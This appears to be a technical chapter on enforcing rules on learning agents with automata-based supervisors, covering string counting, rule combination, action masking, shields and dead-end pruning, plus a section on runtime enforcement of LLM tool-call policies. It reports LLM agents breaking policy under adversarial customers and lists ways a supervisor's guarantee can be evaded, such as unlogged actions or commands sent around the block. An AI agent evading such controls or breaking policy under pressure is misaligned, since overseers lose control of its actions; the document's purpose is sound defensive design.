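The automaton also makes it possible to count the allowed strings of each length. Let *x*(*n*) be the number of strings of length *n* without *rr*. Those that end in *u*, *d* or *l* consist of any allowed string of length *n* − 1 and one of three letters, which gives 3*x*(*n* − 1). Those that end in *r* must have one of the other three letters just before it, and any allowed string of length *n* − 2 can come before that, which gives 3*x*(*n* − 2). Hence, for *n* ≥ 2,

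$$x(n) = 3x(n-1) + 3x(n-2), \qquad x(0)=1,\quad x(1)=4.$$

The same numbers appear in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) as entry *A125145*, which counts the words over four letters that do not contain *aa*.

| Length | Strings without *rr* | All strings | Share allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 15 | 16 | 94% |
| 3 | 57 | 64 | 89% |
| 4 | 216 | 256 | 84% |
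| 10 | 641,520 | 1,048,576 | 61% |
| 20 | about 394 billion | about 1,100 billion | 36% |

These figures ignore the end of the episode. This does not affect them up to length six, because the agent needs at least six moves to reach the goal on the grid.

For large *n*, each extra step multiplies *x*(*n*) by a nearly constant factor *t*. Substituting *tⁿ* for *x*(*n*) turns the recurrence into *t*² = 3*t* + 3, whose positive solution is (3 + √21)/2, or about 3.79. Without the rule the factor is 4, so the allowed share of strings halves about every 13 steps. The same calculation works for any specification automaton. The designer makes a matrix of how many letters lead from each state to each state, and the growth factor is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

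| Rule | States of *H* | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| *r* only once *d* has happened | 2 | 4 |
| No *rr* | 2 | 3.79 |
| No *ud* and no *rl* | 3 | 3.41 |
| *r* only directly after *d* | 2 | 3.30 |
| At most *k* right moves | *k* + 1 | 3 |

The number of states and the growth factor measure different things. A limit of 100 right moves needs 101 states and has the same growth factor as a limit of one. The rule that forbids *r* before the first *d* excludes about half of all long strings, but the allowed share doesn't keep falling as strings get longer, because the rule has no effect once the agent has moved down. Neither the number of states nor the growth factor measures how much harder a rule makes the task. The running rule allows 61% of all strings of length ten, but only four of the 20 shortest routes to the goal.

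Counting the allowed strings can also quickly reveal errors in a translation. With the four actions left, right, forward and backward, a rule against *ll* and *rr* should allow 64 − 14 = 50 strings of length three. The automaton that Raman and colleagues' recipe produces allows 52, and the two extra strings are *lrr* and *rll*. A matching count does not prove an automaton correct, since different languages can have the same number of strings of every length. For a stronger check, two people can translate the rule separately and use software to test, in polynomial time, whether their deterministic automata accept the same language.

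### Combining rules

A designer with several rules usually wants the agent to obey all of them, so the allowed strings are the intersection of the rules' languages. In the automaton for the intersection of two languages, each state is a pair of states, one from each language's automaton. An action has a transition from a pair only if both automata have a transition for it from their states in that pair. The product of *H* with the environment automaton *G* uses the same construction.

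If the two automata have *m* and *n* states, the combined one has at most *mn*. Čevorová and colleagues proved that some pairs need all *mn* states even when every state is marked. Their worst case combines two counting rules, such as allowing the agent to move right at most twice and up at most three times. The separate automata have three and four states, and the combined one needs all 12 pairs because each pair leaves a different number of right and up moves for the rest of the episode. The combined automaton is often smaller. The running rule and Chen's rule against *ud* and *rl* have two and three states, but their combination needs only three because the last action determines what each rule forbids. The size matters to a learning agent because Raman and colleagues' algorithm keeps separate Q-values for every combination of automaton states.

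The combined language is again prefix-closed, but it can leave the agent with nothing to do, as happens when two rules conflict.

The union of two languages is a looser constraint that requires the agent to obey at least one of two rules throughout the episode. It is also prefix-closed. Its automaton tracks both rules until the agent breaks one, then tracks only the other. This takes up to *mn* + *m* + *n* states, or 19 for the two counting rules.

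The complement of a specification language is not prefix-closed unless the rule forbids everything or nothing. For example, negating the running rule gives the set of strings that contain *rr*, which no supervisor can enforce because it lacks λ. The same problem arises when a designer wants strings that obey one rule but break another.

Concatenation and star also preserve prefix closure for nonempty languages. The concatenation *KL* contains every string formed by a member of *K* followed by a member of *L*, so the agent can switch from the first rule to the second at any point. The star *L*\* lets the agent restart the same rule as often as it likes, so many rules no longer restrict the agent. If *L* allows every action as the first step, as the running rule does, *L*\* contains all strings, because the agent can restart the rule after each action.

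Reversing every string in a prefix-closed language does not always produce another prefix-closed language. For example, if *r* may come only directly after *d*, then in the reversed language every *r* must have a *d* directly after it. The reversed language therefore contains *rd* but not its prefix *r*.

The table gives the most states that the smallest automaton for each result can have. Čevorová and colleagues exclude the violation state from their counts, and Brzozowski and colleagues include it. In each column, *m* and *n* are the numbers of states in the original automata for *K* and *L*, counted the same way.

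| Result | Without violation state | With violation state |
|---|---|---|
| Complement of *L* | *n* + 1 | *n* |
| Intersection | *mn* | *mn* − (*m* + *n* − 2) |
| Union | *mn* + *m* + *n* | *mn* |
| Concatenation | *m*·2ⁿ⁻¹ + 2ⁿ − 1 | (*m* + 1)·2ⁿ⁻² |
| Star | 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 |
| Reversal | 2ⁿ − 1 | 2ⁿ⁻¹ |

For *m* and *n* of at least 2, the columns agree once the extra state is counted. Brzozowski and colleagues' proof for concatenation gives (*m* + 1)·2ⁿ⁻², but their summary of results mistakenly gives *m*·2ⁿ⁻². *Complexity of Prefix-Convex Regular Languages* (Brzozowski and Sinnamon, 2016) confirms the larger figure.

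The exponential entries arise because the combined automaton has to track a set of the original automaton's states. Under the star, the string does not determine when the agent last started afresh, so the supervisor keeps the set of all states the original automaton might now be in. This set always includes the initial state, because the agent may have just started afresh. The violation state can be left out, because an attempt that reaches it cannot continue. Each of the other *n* − 2 states may or may not belong, which gives 2ⁿ⁻² sets, and one more state represents a violation under every possible division of the string. For reversal, the automaton reads the string from its end and keeps the set of states from which the part read so far would lead to a violation. This set always includes the violation state, and each of the other *n* − 1 states may or may not belong, which gives 2ⁿ⁻¹ sets.

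For regular languages in general, the corresponding maxima are ¾·2ⁿ for the star and 2ⁿ for reversal. Prefix closure cuts the worst case to about a third for the star and to half for reversal, but the growth is still exponential. Brzozowski and Sinnamon construct a single family of prefix-closed languages that, with small changes to its letters, reaches all the maxima for prefix-closed languages. It uses four letters, the same as the number of moves in the grid. They suggest using such families to test how large an automaton software can handle.

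### Rules that need an unlimited counter

Some prefix-closed rules have no finite automaton, such as the earlier rule that the agent may never have moved left more often than right. Similarly, a rule for a library robot that can *lend* a book or accept a *return* could be that there must never be more returns than loans. Because this rule applies after every action, the string *return lend* breaks it at the first action, even though the totals are equal at the end.

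No finite automaton can generate this language. Suppose one with *n* states did. Of the *n* + 1 strings made up of 0 to *n* loans, two must lead to the same state. Call their numbers of loans *i* and *j*, with *i* smaller than *j*. The automaton must then allow *j* returns after both strings or after neither, but the robot may accept *j* returns after *j* loans and not after *i*, which is a contradiction. Each number of loans therefore has a different set of allowed continuations, called a quotient, so the language has infinitely many quotients. Brzozowski and Sinnamon note that a language is regular if and only if it has finitely many quotients.

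The designer can often limit how many books are out at once. If the library owns 500 books, at most 500 can be out, and an automaton with 501 states enforces the rule exactly. If there is no such limit, the designer can disable *lend* once *k* books are out. Alternatively, the automaton can stay in its last state when the robot lends more than *k* books. It then blocks every forbidden return, but may also block legitimate ones because it does not count the extra loans.

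The designer can also replace the finite automaton with a Petri net, a model that stores counts as tokens. Lacerda's method can produce a supervisor in this form. In a Petri net for the library, each loan adds a token and each return removes one, so a return is possible only while a token remains. The net can hold any number of tokens, so it can express the rule without limiting the number of outstanding loans. But a learning agent that keeps separate Q-values for every supervisor state would then need a table of unlimited size.

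## How the automaton blocks actions while the agent runs

While the agent runs, the supervisor needs only the transition table and current state of the specification automaton *H*. Before each action, it looks up which actions have a transition from that state, and the agent must pick one of them.

### One time step

Each episode starts with *H* in its initial state and the agent in its starting state. The loop Chen describes then repeats the following steps.

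1. List the enabled actions, which are those with a transition from *H*'s current state.
2. If the list is empty, end the episode, because the agent has reached a dead end.
3. Let the policy choose an action from the list, given the state of the environment.
4. Carry out the action. The environment moves to its next state and returns a reward, and the agent updates its Q-values.
5. Move *H* along the transition for that action.
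6. If the agent has reached the goal, end the episode.

If *H* has *m* states and the agent has *k* actions, the table has *mk* entries. Step 1 reads *k* of them and step 5 reads one. The rule against two right moves in a row takes five lookups per time step in a table of eight entries, plus one bit of memory for the current state. The number of lookups per step doesn't depend on the length of the episode. A supervisor that stored the action string and reread it before every choice would read about 500,000 letters in an episode of 1,000 steps.

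On the 4-by-4 grid, the loop handles "right, up, right" as follows.

| Agent's cell | State of *H* | Enabled actions | Action taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | *u*, *r*, *d*, *l* | *r* |
| 1 | 1 | *u*, *d*, *l* | *u* (bumps into the border) |
| 1 | 0 | *u*, *r*, *d*, *l* | *r* |
| 2 | 1 | *u*, *d*, *l* | |

Suppose instead that the agent tries to go right twice, because *r* has the highest Q-value in cell 1. After the first *r*, *H* is in state 1 and the list contains only *u*, *d* and *l*, so the agent has to take the best of those three. It never takes the second *r* and so receives no reward or penalty for it.

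### Why the automaton is enough

The supervisor Π allows the actions that keep the whole action string inside the specification language *L*. Chen's Proposition 5.1 shows that the automaton *H* can replace Π if *H* generates *L*, uses the same actions as the environment automaton *G*, and has only reachable, marked states.

For any allowed string *w*, the list in step 1 is Π(*w*), because *w* takes *H* to one state, and that state has a transition for *a* exactly when *wa* is in *L*.

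In Chen's proof, *H* and *G* run side by side and generate the intersection of *L*(*H*) and *L*(*G*), just as the automata for two combined rules do. Since *L*(*H*) is *L*, and *L* lies inside *L*(*G*), the intersection is *L*, the same language the agent produces under Π. Under the proposition, the supervised agent also completes its task on the right strings. A string counts as complete if it ends in a marked state of both automata. Every state of *H* is marked, so completion depends only on the goal of *G*. If the designer left state 1 unmarked, three of the four shortest permitted routes would count as incomplete, because they end in *r*.

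This proof uses *G*, but the loop runs without it. The real environment determines where each action leads, and *H* takes only the actions as input. Chen therefore remarks that a designer can build the supervisor without explicit knowledge of *G*'s transitions. The same two-state automaton works on a larger grid or in an unmapped warehouse. It also works on a slippery floor, where a right command sometimes moves the robot down, because the letters record commands. The automaton for a rule about places, however, depends on the map.

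Some questions require a model. For example, a state of *H* with no transitions is a possible dead end, but we need a model to tell whether the agent can get there before reaching the goal.

### The product of rule and environment

To answer such questions, a designer can combine the two automata into their product, written *H*‖*G*, by pairing their states in the same way as for two rules. From the pair (*h*, *g*), an action *a* that both automata allow leads to

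$$\delta\big((h,g),a\big) = \big(\delta_H(h,a),\ \delta_G(g,a)\big).$$

A pair is marked if both its members are, and Chen's definition keeps only the pairs that the product can reach from the start.

With two states of *H* and 16 cells, there are 32 possible pairs, of which 28 are reachable. *H* is in state 0 at the start and after any move other than *r*. The agent can then be in any of the 16 cells, which gives 16 pairs. After *r*, *H* is in state 1, and the agent has either moved one column to the right or bumped into the right-hand border. It therefore cannot be in the left-hand column (cells 0, 4, 8 and 12), which leaves 12 pairs.

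Every reachable pair has at least three enabled actions, so the running rule creates no dead ends. The designer can run the agent without building the product, because running *H* beside the real environment steps through the same pairs one at a time.

### Blocking by state and blocking by history

In the product, the pair of state 1 and cell 1 never allows *r*, and the pair of state 0 and cell 1 always does. So a block that depends on history in the grid depends only on the current state in the product. Whether pruning counts as static or dynamic depends partly on what the designer includes in the state.

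Chen nevertheless presents dynamic pruning as the method's novelty and describes the action pruning in earlier work as static, but some of it was dynamic. In *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Quint, Xu and colleagues (2019) run a finite automaton beside a learning agent and use it to block actions. One of their rules, against "dithering", forbids the sequences left, right, left, right and right, left, right, left. Another forbids four moves in the same direction in a row, which is the running rule with a limit of three instead of one. Under both rules, whether the agent may go left in a given situation of a video game depends on its recent moves. Neto's supervisor, which blocked sequences of events, is even older.

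Chen also counts shields as static methods. A shield is a component that keeps a learning agent from breaking a safety rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build theirs from a temporal-logic specification, which can express the running rule in one line. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022), the specification is a safety automaton that reads a sequence of inputs and outputs and accepts it if the run ends in a safe state. Such an automaton stores information about the past in the same way as *H*. Utrecht University's *Lecture 4* compares shields to reward machines, which also carry a state from step to step.

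Chen's description does fit some shields. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a tool whose shield maps each state of an environment model to a set of allowed actions. The shield blocks an action if the risk of eventually reaching an unsafe state is above a threshold. It has no memory of its own, but a designer can add the state of *H* to the model to enforce an order of actions.

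The blocking mechanism is not new. Chen's coverage condition, which determines whether an agent under a blocking rule can still try every action in every state, is more likely to be original.

### Removing an action or replacing it

The loop removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses, which programmers call masking. Alternatively, it can let the policy choose freely and replace the action if it breaks the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues describe both, and Pranger and Könighofer call them pre-shields and post-shields.

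Both keep the action string inside the language, but they change the policy's probabilities differently. Masking usually rescales the probabilities of the enabled actions so that they again add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a) = \frac{\pi(a)}{\sum_{b\ \text{enabled}} \pi(b)}.$$

Suppose the agent has just moved right into cell 1, where its policy would choose *r* with probability 0.6.

| Method | *u* | *r* | *d* | *l* |
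|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Mask *r* and rescale | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Replace *r* with the next-best action, here *d* | 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Replace *r* with a fixed action, here *l* | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

Masking preserves the ratios between the remaining actions, while replacement gives all of *r*'s probability to one action. Making the policy draw again until it picks an enabled action gives the same probabilities as masking. For example, the probability of *d* is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6² × 0.2 + … = 0.5. Chen requires only that disabled actions have probability zero and enabled ones a positive probability, which is true of every method in the table except "no rule".

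Quint and colleagues use replacement. Before the agent acts, their program checks whether the chosen action would take the automaton to a violating state. If it would, the program tries the next-best action, and continues down the ranking until one passes. When the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, this gives the same action as masking. But the method needs a ranking of the actions, which not every learning algorithm provides.

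Replacement can also distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent chooses *r* in cell 1, the supervisor substitutes *d*, and the agent lands in cell 5. If the agent credits the outcome to *r*, it updates its Q-value for going right in cell 1 with the results of going down. It will then rely on that wrong value on later visits when *r* is allowed. A Q-learning agent avoids this error if it updates the Q-value of the action it carried out. Some other algorithms also use the probability with which the policy chose the action, and replacement changes that probability without updating the value the algorithm uses. Pranger and Könighofer therefore warn that correcting actions can bias the learning signal. The advantage of replacement is that it works with any learning algorithm, whereas masking requires one that accepts a list of allowed actions.

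The methods also need a rule for what to do when the list of allowed actions is empty. Chen's loop ends the episode. When no action is safe enough, Pranger and Könighofer's tool allows the least risky ones, so the agent keeps going but may violate the specification. Stopping is probably better for the faulty motor drive, but a car on a motorway may have no safe way to stop.

### What breaks the guarantee

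The guarantee applies to the string that *H* reads, so it holds for the agent's real behaviour only if that string matches the actions the agent actually takes. If the program fails to record an *r*, *H* stays in state 0 and allows another. A spurious *u* in the log is just as harmful, because it returns *H* to state 0 after a right move. A spurious *r* only blocks a harmless action. When the supervisor replaces an action, *H* has to read the replacement, not the original choice.

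The hardware can also cause a mismatch. Pranger and Könighofer's test environments include "sticky actions", where the agent may repeat an action several times after choosing it once. If a motor behaves like this, a single *r* in the log can stand for two right turns, and the automaton cannot detect the second turn.

Resetting *H* at the start of each episode can miss a forbidden sequence that spans two episodes. If an agent follows the permitted route *rdrddr* in two successive episodes, it ends the first with a right move and begins the second with another. Each episode's action string obeys the rule, but the motor receives two right commands in a row, unless someone drives the robot back to the start in between. If the danger carries over between episodes, *H* should keep its state instead of resetting.

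An agent can also evade a rule by using an action that the rule doesn't mention. In some of the video games that Quint and colleagues use, the agent can move diagonally, so it could easily evade a rule against repeated left moves by moving left and up. They prevent this with a translation function that turns the game's actions into letters and counts all leftward moves as left.

Finally, the policy has to obey the block. Chen assumes it always does and acknowledges this as a limitation. If the agent's program can send commands straight to the motor, the agent can take actions that are not on the list of enabled actions. It can also do so if the designer removes the supervisor after training. Because the agent never experienced the forbidden sequences, it has had no reason to learn to avoid them. When Quint and colleagues blocked actions only during training, violations occurred afterwards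 in seven of their eight tests.

### Tool calls by language models

A large language model can act as an agent by issuing tool calls, which are requests to run a program such as a database search. Rules about these calls often concern their sequence. For example, the agent may have to identify a customer before it opens that customer's order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, a system that enforces such rules only at run time. The model's training does not change, and the agent does not learn from the calls that AGENT-C blocks.

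The rule language has five main predicates:

- *Before(a, b)* requires an earlier call to *b* whenever the agent calls *a*.
- *After(a, b)* requires a later call to *b* whenever the agent calls *a*.
- *Seq(a, b)* requires that the run contain a call to *a* followed at some point by a call to *b*.
- *Forall* places a condition on every call to a tool.
- *Exists* requires at least one call that meets a condition.

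Rules can also refer to the contents of a call, the results of earlier calls and the current state of the tools. For example, the agent may open an order only if the customer it identified placed that order. Names and order numbers can take infinitely many values, so no finite table can list every enabled call. AGENT-C therefore translates the rule and the calls so far into logical formulas. When the model proposes a call, a solver (a program that tests whether formulas can all be true together) checks whether some continuation could still satisfy the rule.

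This test allows every call that stays within the prefix closure of the rule. If the agent must close every file it opens, AGENT-C lets it open a file because a later call can still close it. If the model then tries to finish with the file open, AGENT-C ends the session with an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run that ends normally obeys the specification, but a run that ends in an error may leave the file open. They also note that the specification language has no predicate that can refer to the step immediately before or after another, so it cannot yet express the rule against two right moves in a row.

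When a call fails the test, the model has to generate another. With models whose internal probabilities are accessible, AGENT-C goes back to the start of the call and generates it again. With commercial models, it has to submit the whole prompt again. On Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested, the agent succeeded in 42% of retail tasks when AGENT-C went back to the start of the call and in 37% when it resubmitted the prompt.

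Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline simulated customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. To each group they added 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer tries to get the agent to break the policy. The table gives results for the ordinary tasks, where "success" means the agent completed the task and obeyed the policy.

| Tasks | Model | Obeyed policy, without → with AGENT-C | Success, without → with AGENT-C |
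|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | Qwen3-32B | 37.7% → 100% | 25.5% → 53.3% |
| Retail | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% → 100% | 76.5% → 80.5% |
| Retail | GPT-5 | 91.9% → 100% | 71.0% → 73.6% |
| Airline | Qwen3-32B | 35.3% → 100% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Airline | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% → 100% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| Airline | GPT-5 | 71.3% → 100% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of cases without AGENT-C and in none with it.

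The design should produce the perfect obedience scores, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. The success rates are more informative, because blocking actions could easily have kept the agents from finishing their tasks, yet success rose for every model. Part of the rise may come from how success is defined, since an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completes by breaking the policy. AGENT-C also did not always have the highest success rate. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec, a rival rule-based system, reached 38.7%, although it obeyed the policy in only 79% of tasks.

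Checking each call with a solver takes far longer than looking up a row in a table. Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per ordinary task with AGENT-C and 333 seconds without it, an increase of 44%.

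## What holds for an unfinished run and what does not

Many episodes stop before the agent reaches its goal, because the program cuts them off after a set number of steps, the battery dies or someone presses a stop button. If a supervisor confines the agent to a prefix-closed language, the agent has obeyed the specification no matter when the episode stops. Its task may still be unfinished, and it may have stopped because the specification allowed no further action.

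### What the rule guarantees at every step

Let *L* be the specification language and *w* the action string when the run stops. The supervisor keeps *w* in *L*, and because *L* is prefix-closed, every prefix of *w* is in *L* too. The agent has therefore complied at every step, and a programmer can cut the episode off at any point without creating a violation. A rule requiring an even number of right moves is not prefix-closed, so a time limit could create a violation by stopping the agent between its third and fourth right moves.

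If no supervisor blocks the agent and it breaks a prefix-closed rule, the first violation is a single action, the last one in the shortest bad prefix. Under the rule against two right moves in a row, the first violation in *drurrd* is the fifth action. An engineer can find it by running the specification automaton *H* on the log until a transition is missing. A finished run with three right moves also breaks the rule that requires an even number of them, but none of the three moves is the violation.

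No later action can repair a bad prefix, so an observer can report the violation as soon as it occurs. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with liveness properties, whose violations an observer cannot detect from any finite part of an infinite run.

The guarantee also covers exploration, because the supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. An agent in its first episode, with every Q-value at zero, obeys the rule just as a trained one does. Without a supervisor, even an agent that has learned to avoid a second right move will sometimes make one while exploring. If it has a 0.1 probability of picking at random among the four moves, it repeats a right move with probability 0.1 × ¼ = 0.025 at each opportunity. After 28 opportunities, it is more likely than not to have broken the rule.

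Small error rates add up in the same way over long runs. If a policy breaks the rule with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one violation in 1,000 steps is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63.$$

The probability of a violation passes one half at step 693. To keep it at 1% over 1,000 steps, the policy would have to err no more than about once in 100,000 steps. Exact blocking keeps the probability at zero for runs of any length, as long as *H* reads the actions that the agent actually takes.

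### Runs that obey the rule and still go wrong

An agent can obey the rule and still leave the world in a bad state, as the valve robot does if it loses power just after *open*. Schneider mentions an electronic commerce policy under which no customer may pay for a service that the seller then fails to provide. A supervisor has to allow the payment, because the service may follow. If the system crashes before it does, the customer has paid for nothing, and disabling further actions does not help. The designer could require the service to come first, but that moves the risk to the seller.

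An agent can also run out of permitted actions. Chen notes in Remark 5.1 that an agent stuck at such a dead end still meets the specification, which follows from the guarantee for stopped runs. In Chen's model every action is possible in every state of the environment, so only *H* can cause a dead end. Chen requires *H* to be trim, meaning that the automaton can reach every state and can get from every state to a marked one. This requirement doesn't prevent dead ends, because every state of *H* is marked, and so a state with no exits already satisfies the second condition.

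Dead ends can also mislead a learning agent. The Q-learning update takes a maximum over the next state's actions, and a dead end has none, so the programmer has to choose a value. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, without discounting, and the agent is six steps from the goal and four from a dead end. If the program gives both endings a future value of 0, the agent learns to go to the dead end, because the total reward is −4 for getting stuck and −6 for reaching the goal.

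### Two harmless rules that stop every run

Suppose an agent has two actions, *a* and *b*, and no goal. One rule forbids taking *a* twice in a row. By itself, this rule always leaves *b* available. Another rule allows *b* at most three times and, by itself, always leaves *a* available. The combined automaton has eight states, which record how many times the agent has taken *b* and whether its last action was *a*. The table shows the enabled actions in each state.

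| Times *b* taken | Last action was not *a* | Last action was *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| 1 | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| 2 | *a*, *b* | *b* |
| 3 | *a* | none |

Every run ends in the bottom right-hand cell. Three *b*s can separate at most four *a*s, so the longest run is *abababa*, with seven steps, and the shortest is *bbba*, with four. An agent in that cell has broken no rule, but any further action would break one.

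A standard test for conflicts between languages does not detect this one. *On the Computation of Supremal Sublanguages Relevant to Supervisory Control* (Moor, Baier and colleagues) calls two languages nonconflicting if the prefix closure of their intersection equals the intersection of their prefix closures. When both languages are prefix-closed, both sides equal the intersection of the languages, so the test always succeeds. *Supervisory Control of Non-Terminating Processes* (Moor, 2017) defines a condition that does detect this conflict. Two sets of infinite runs are locally non-conflicting if every string that begins a run in each set has a one-action extension that also begins a run in each. The string *abababa* can begin an infinite run under either rule, but it has no such extension.

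A language is called complete if every string in it can be extended by one action to another string in the language. The union of two complete languages is complete, but their intersection may not be. Adding a rule means taking an intersection, so designers have to check for dead ends again each time they add one, even if every rule passed the check on its own.

### Deleting the dead ends

To prevent dead ends, the supervisor has to block the moves that lead to them. The designer deletes every state without exits and the transitions into it. This may leave other states without exits, so the designer repeats the step until every remaining state has an exit. Moor and colleagues apply a procedure of this kind to the product of specification and environment, which gives the largest complete language contained in the original one. The procedure always finishes because it only removes states and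 transitions from a finite automaton.

For the two rules over *a* and *b*, the procedure deletes every state. It first deletes the dead end in the table. The state to its left then has no exit, because its only action led to the dead end. Once that state is deleted, an agent that has taken *b* twice and has just taken *a* has no move left either. The deletions continue one state at a time until they reach the start. Moor and colleagues describe their version as removing transitions into states without exits. Taken literally, this leaves the start state in place, because no transition leads into it, so a program has to check that state separately.

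The procedure deletes everything exactly when *H* has no loop reachable from its initial state. A loop survives because each of its states has an exit to the next. Without a loop, an automaton with *m* states can make at most *m* − 1 moves, and the procedure deletes states from the ends of the runs back to the start. The string *abababa* reaches this limit, since its seven moves pass through all eight states. For the agent to run forever, the designer has to relax one of the rules or add an action, such as waiting, that neither rule restricts.

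In other cases the procedure removes only part of the language. Suppose the agent has a third action, *c*, and the rules are that it may never take *a* twice in a row and that once it has taken *c* it may take only *a* from then on. After *ca*, no action is allowed. The designer deletes the state after *ca* and then the state after *c*, which leaves all strings of *a* and *b* without *aa*. The supervisor now disables *c* from the start, even though taking *c* breaks neither rule. The repaired specification is stricter than the original, and the designer should check that the loss is acceptable.

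### Tasks with a goal

An agent that has reached its goal needs no further move, so pruning must keep the goal even if it has no exits. For a limit of six actions on the 4-by-4 grid, the automaton has no loop, so pruning it on its own deletes everything, even though the agent needs only six moves to get from cell 0 to cell 15. Instead, the designer takes the product of the rule and the grid, marks the pairs in which the agent is at the goal, and deletes every pair from which the agent can't reach a marked pair. This leaves the 20 shortest routes and their prefixes.

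Control theorists call a system nonblocking if it can always still reach a marked state. This is a stronger requirement than having no dead ends, because an agent may be able to move forever without being able to finish. Moor calls this livelock. Suppose the goal is three columns to the right of the agent, which may move right at most three times. The agent can always go up, down or left, so it never meets a dead end. But if it goes right and then left, it no longer has enough right moves to reach the goal.

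The product for this rule has 40 reachable pairs, each made up of a cell and the number of right moves used. The agent can still reach the goal from only 16 of them, those where every right move has brought it one column closer and no left move has taken it back. Once the designer deletes the other 24, the supervisor disables *l* everywhere except in the left-hand column, where a left move only bumps into the border. If the limit were two right moves, the designer would have to delete every pair.

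If the supervisor can block every action, one backward search from the goal finds all the pairs to keep. The search also removes dead ends short of the goal, since the goal can't be reached from them. Deciding what to delete is more complicated when there are events the supervisor can't block.

Nonblocking means that the agent can reach the goal, not that it will. Moor makes a similar point about physical processes. The mathematical condition on the model has to come with an assumption that the process eventually does what the model says it can do. Random exploration provides this for a learning agent. Suppose each enabled action has a probability of at least *p*, and the goal is never more than *m* steps away. In any *m* steps, the agent then reaches the goal with probability at least *pᵐ*, so the probability that it misses the goal in *k* such stretches is at most

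$$(1-p^m)^k,$$

which approaches zero as *k* grows. An agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value has no such protection. If its estimates are wrong, it can go up and down the same column for ever.

#### When the designer needs a model

Without a model of the environment, the designer can prune only *H*. If every action is possible in every state, as in Chen's model, this removes all dead ends, but it may remove too much, as with the limit of six actions. Pruning *H* also cannot ensure that the agent can still reach the goal.

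If the environment can make actions impossible, pruning *H* may remove too little. Moor describes a machine with a stack that holds up to two workpieces. The machine can feed a workpiece from the stack, signal that the stack is empty, or reload. Under a rule against reloading, *H* always allows feeding and signalling. But once the stack is empty and the machine has signalled, it can only reload, which the rule forbids, so it stops. Pruning *H* does not remove this dead end because it appears only in the product of the rule and the machine.

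The model must also track what the agent or machine can actually do. In a variant of the example, the stack starts with one or two workpieces, and a reload adds one or two. After the machine has fed one workpiece, signalled and reloaded, the event string does not determine whether the stack is full. An automaton built from the strings alone lists both feeding and reloading as possible. If a supervisor disables feeding and relies on a reload, the machine gets stuck whenever the stack is full.

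### "Eventually" and deadlines

Suppose a robot has an additional action, *recharge*, and the rule is that it must recharge eventually. As a language, this rule is the set of strings that contain *recharge*. Any string without *recharge* can be extended to one in the set, because the robot can recharge next. The prefix closure therefore contains every string, and its supervisor never disables an action. The largest prefix-closed subset is empty, because the empty string λ contains no *recharge*, so this subset has no supervisor.

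Alpern and Schneider observe that the only property that is both a safety property and a liveness property is the one that every execution satisfies. A supervisor that only blocks actions can enforce only safety properties, so it cannot enforce any other liveness property.

A deadline solves the problem. If at least one of every ten consecutive actions must be *recharge*, a string that contains ten other actions in a row breaks the rule for good, so the language is prefix-closed. Its automaton has ten states, which count the actions since the last recharge from zero to nine. In the last state, the supervisor disables every action except *recharge*. It can't make the robot recharge, but the learning loop requires the agent to choose an enabled action at each step. A requirement that something good happen eventually is a classic liveness property, but with a time limit it has many characteristics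 of safety. Henzinger (1992) discusses this shift for real-time systems in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*.

A deadline is often closer to what the designer wanted than a requirement that something eventually happen. Heim and Dimitrova's *Taming Large Bounds in Synthesis from Bounded-Liveness Specifications* gives the example of an office door that must stay locked at night and unlocked during the day, and must eventually open if there is a fire. If a fire starts at night, a controller can satisfy all three requirements by waiting until morning to open the door.

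#### What a deadline costs

A deadline of *n* steps needs *n* states. On the grid with five actions, a Q-table has 80 entries. With separate Q-values for each state of *H*, a ten-step deadline raises this to 800 and a 1,000-step deadline to 80,000. Heim and Dimitrova point out that this kind of growth is linear in the bound but exponential in the number of digits needed to write it, since each extra digit means about ten times as many states. When they build a controller from a specification, they use countdown timers to avoid listing the states. A running supervisor can also store the count as a single number, so large deadlines mainly increase the size of the Q-table and the work of searching for dead ends.

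Two deadlines can also conflict. Suppose the robot must both recharge and send a report at least once in every ten actions. After nine actions with neither, one rule allows only recharging and the other allows only reporting, so the robot has no allowed action. Pruning removes this state, and the supervisor then makes the robot recharge or report by its ninth action.

The deadline also limits where the robot can go. Suppose it patrols the grid without a goal and can charge only in cell 0. The designer has to include this charging restriction in the model, because otherwise the robot could satisfy the rule by issuing the *recharge* command anywhere, with no effect on the battery. Pruning the product then removes every state from which the robot can't get back in time. With a ten-step deadline, the robot can go at most four moves from cell 0, since five moves out and five back leave no step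 for charging, so it can never visit cells 11, 14 or 15. It needs a deadline of at least 13 steps to reach cell 15, which is six moves away.

Designers can sometimes replace an "eventually" requirement with a rule that doesn't count steps. In Moor's example, a stack feeder needs maintenance that is possible only when the stack is empty, so the stack must eventually become empty. A supervisor that can block only reloading has to stop the reloads at some point, but "eventually" doesn't determine when. Moor suggests allowing a reload only directly after the signal that the stack is empty. This rule prevents anyone from topping up a half-full stack, and it works only if the surrounding system keeps taking workpieces.

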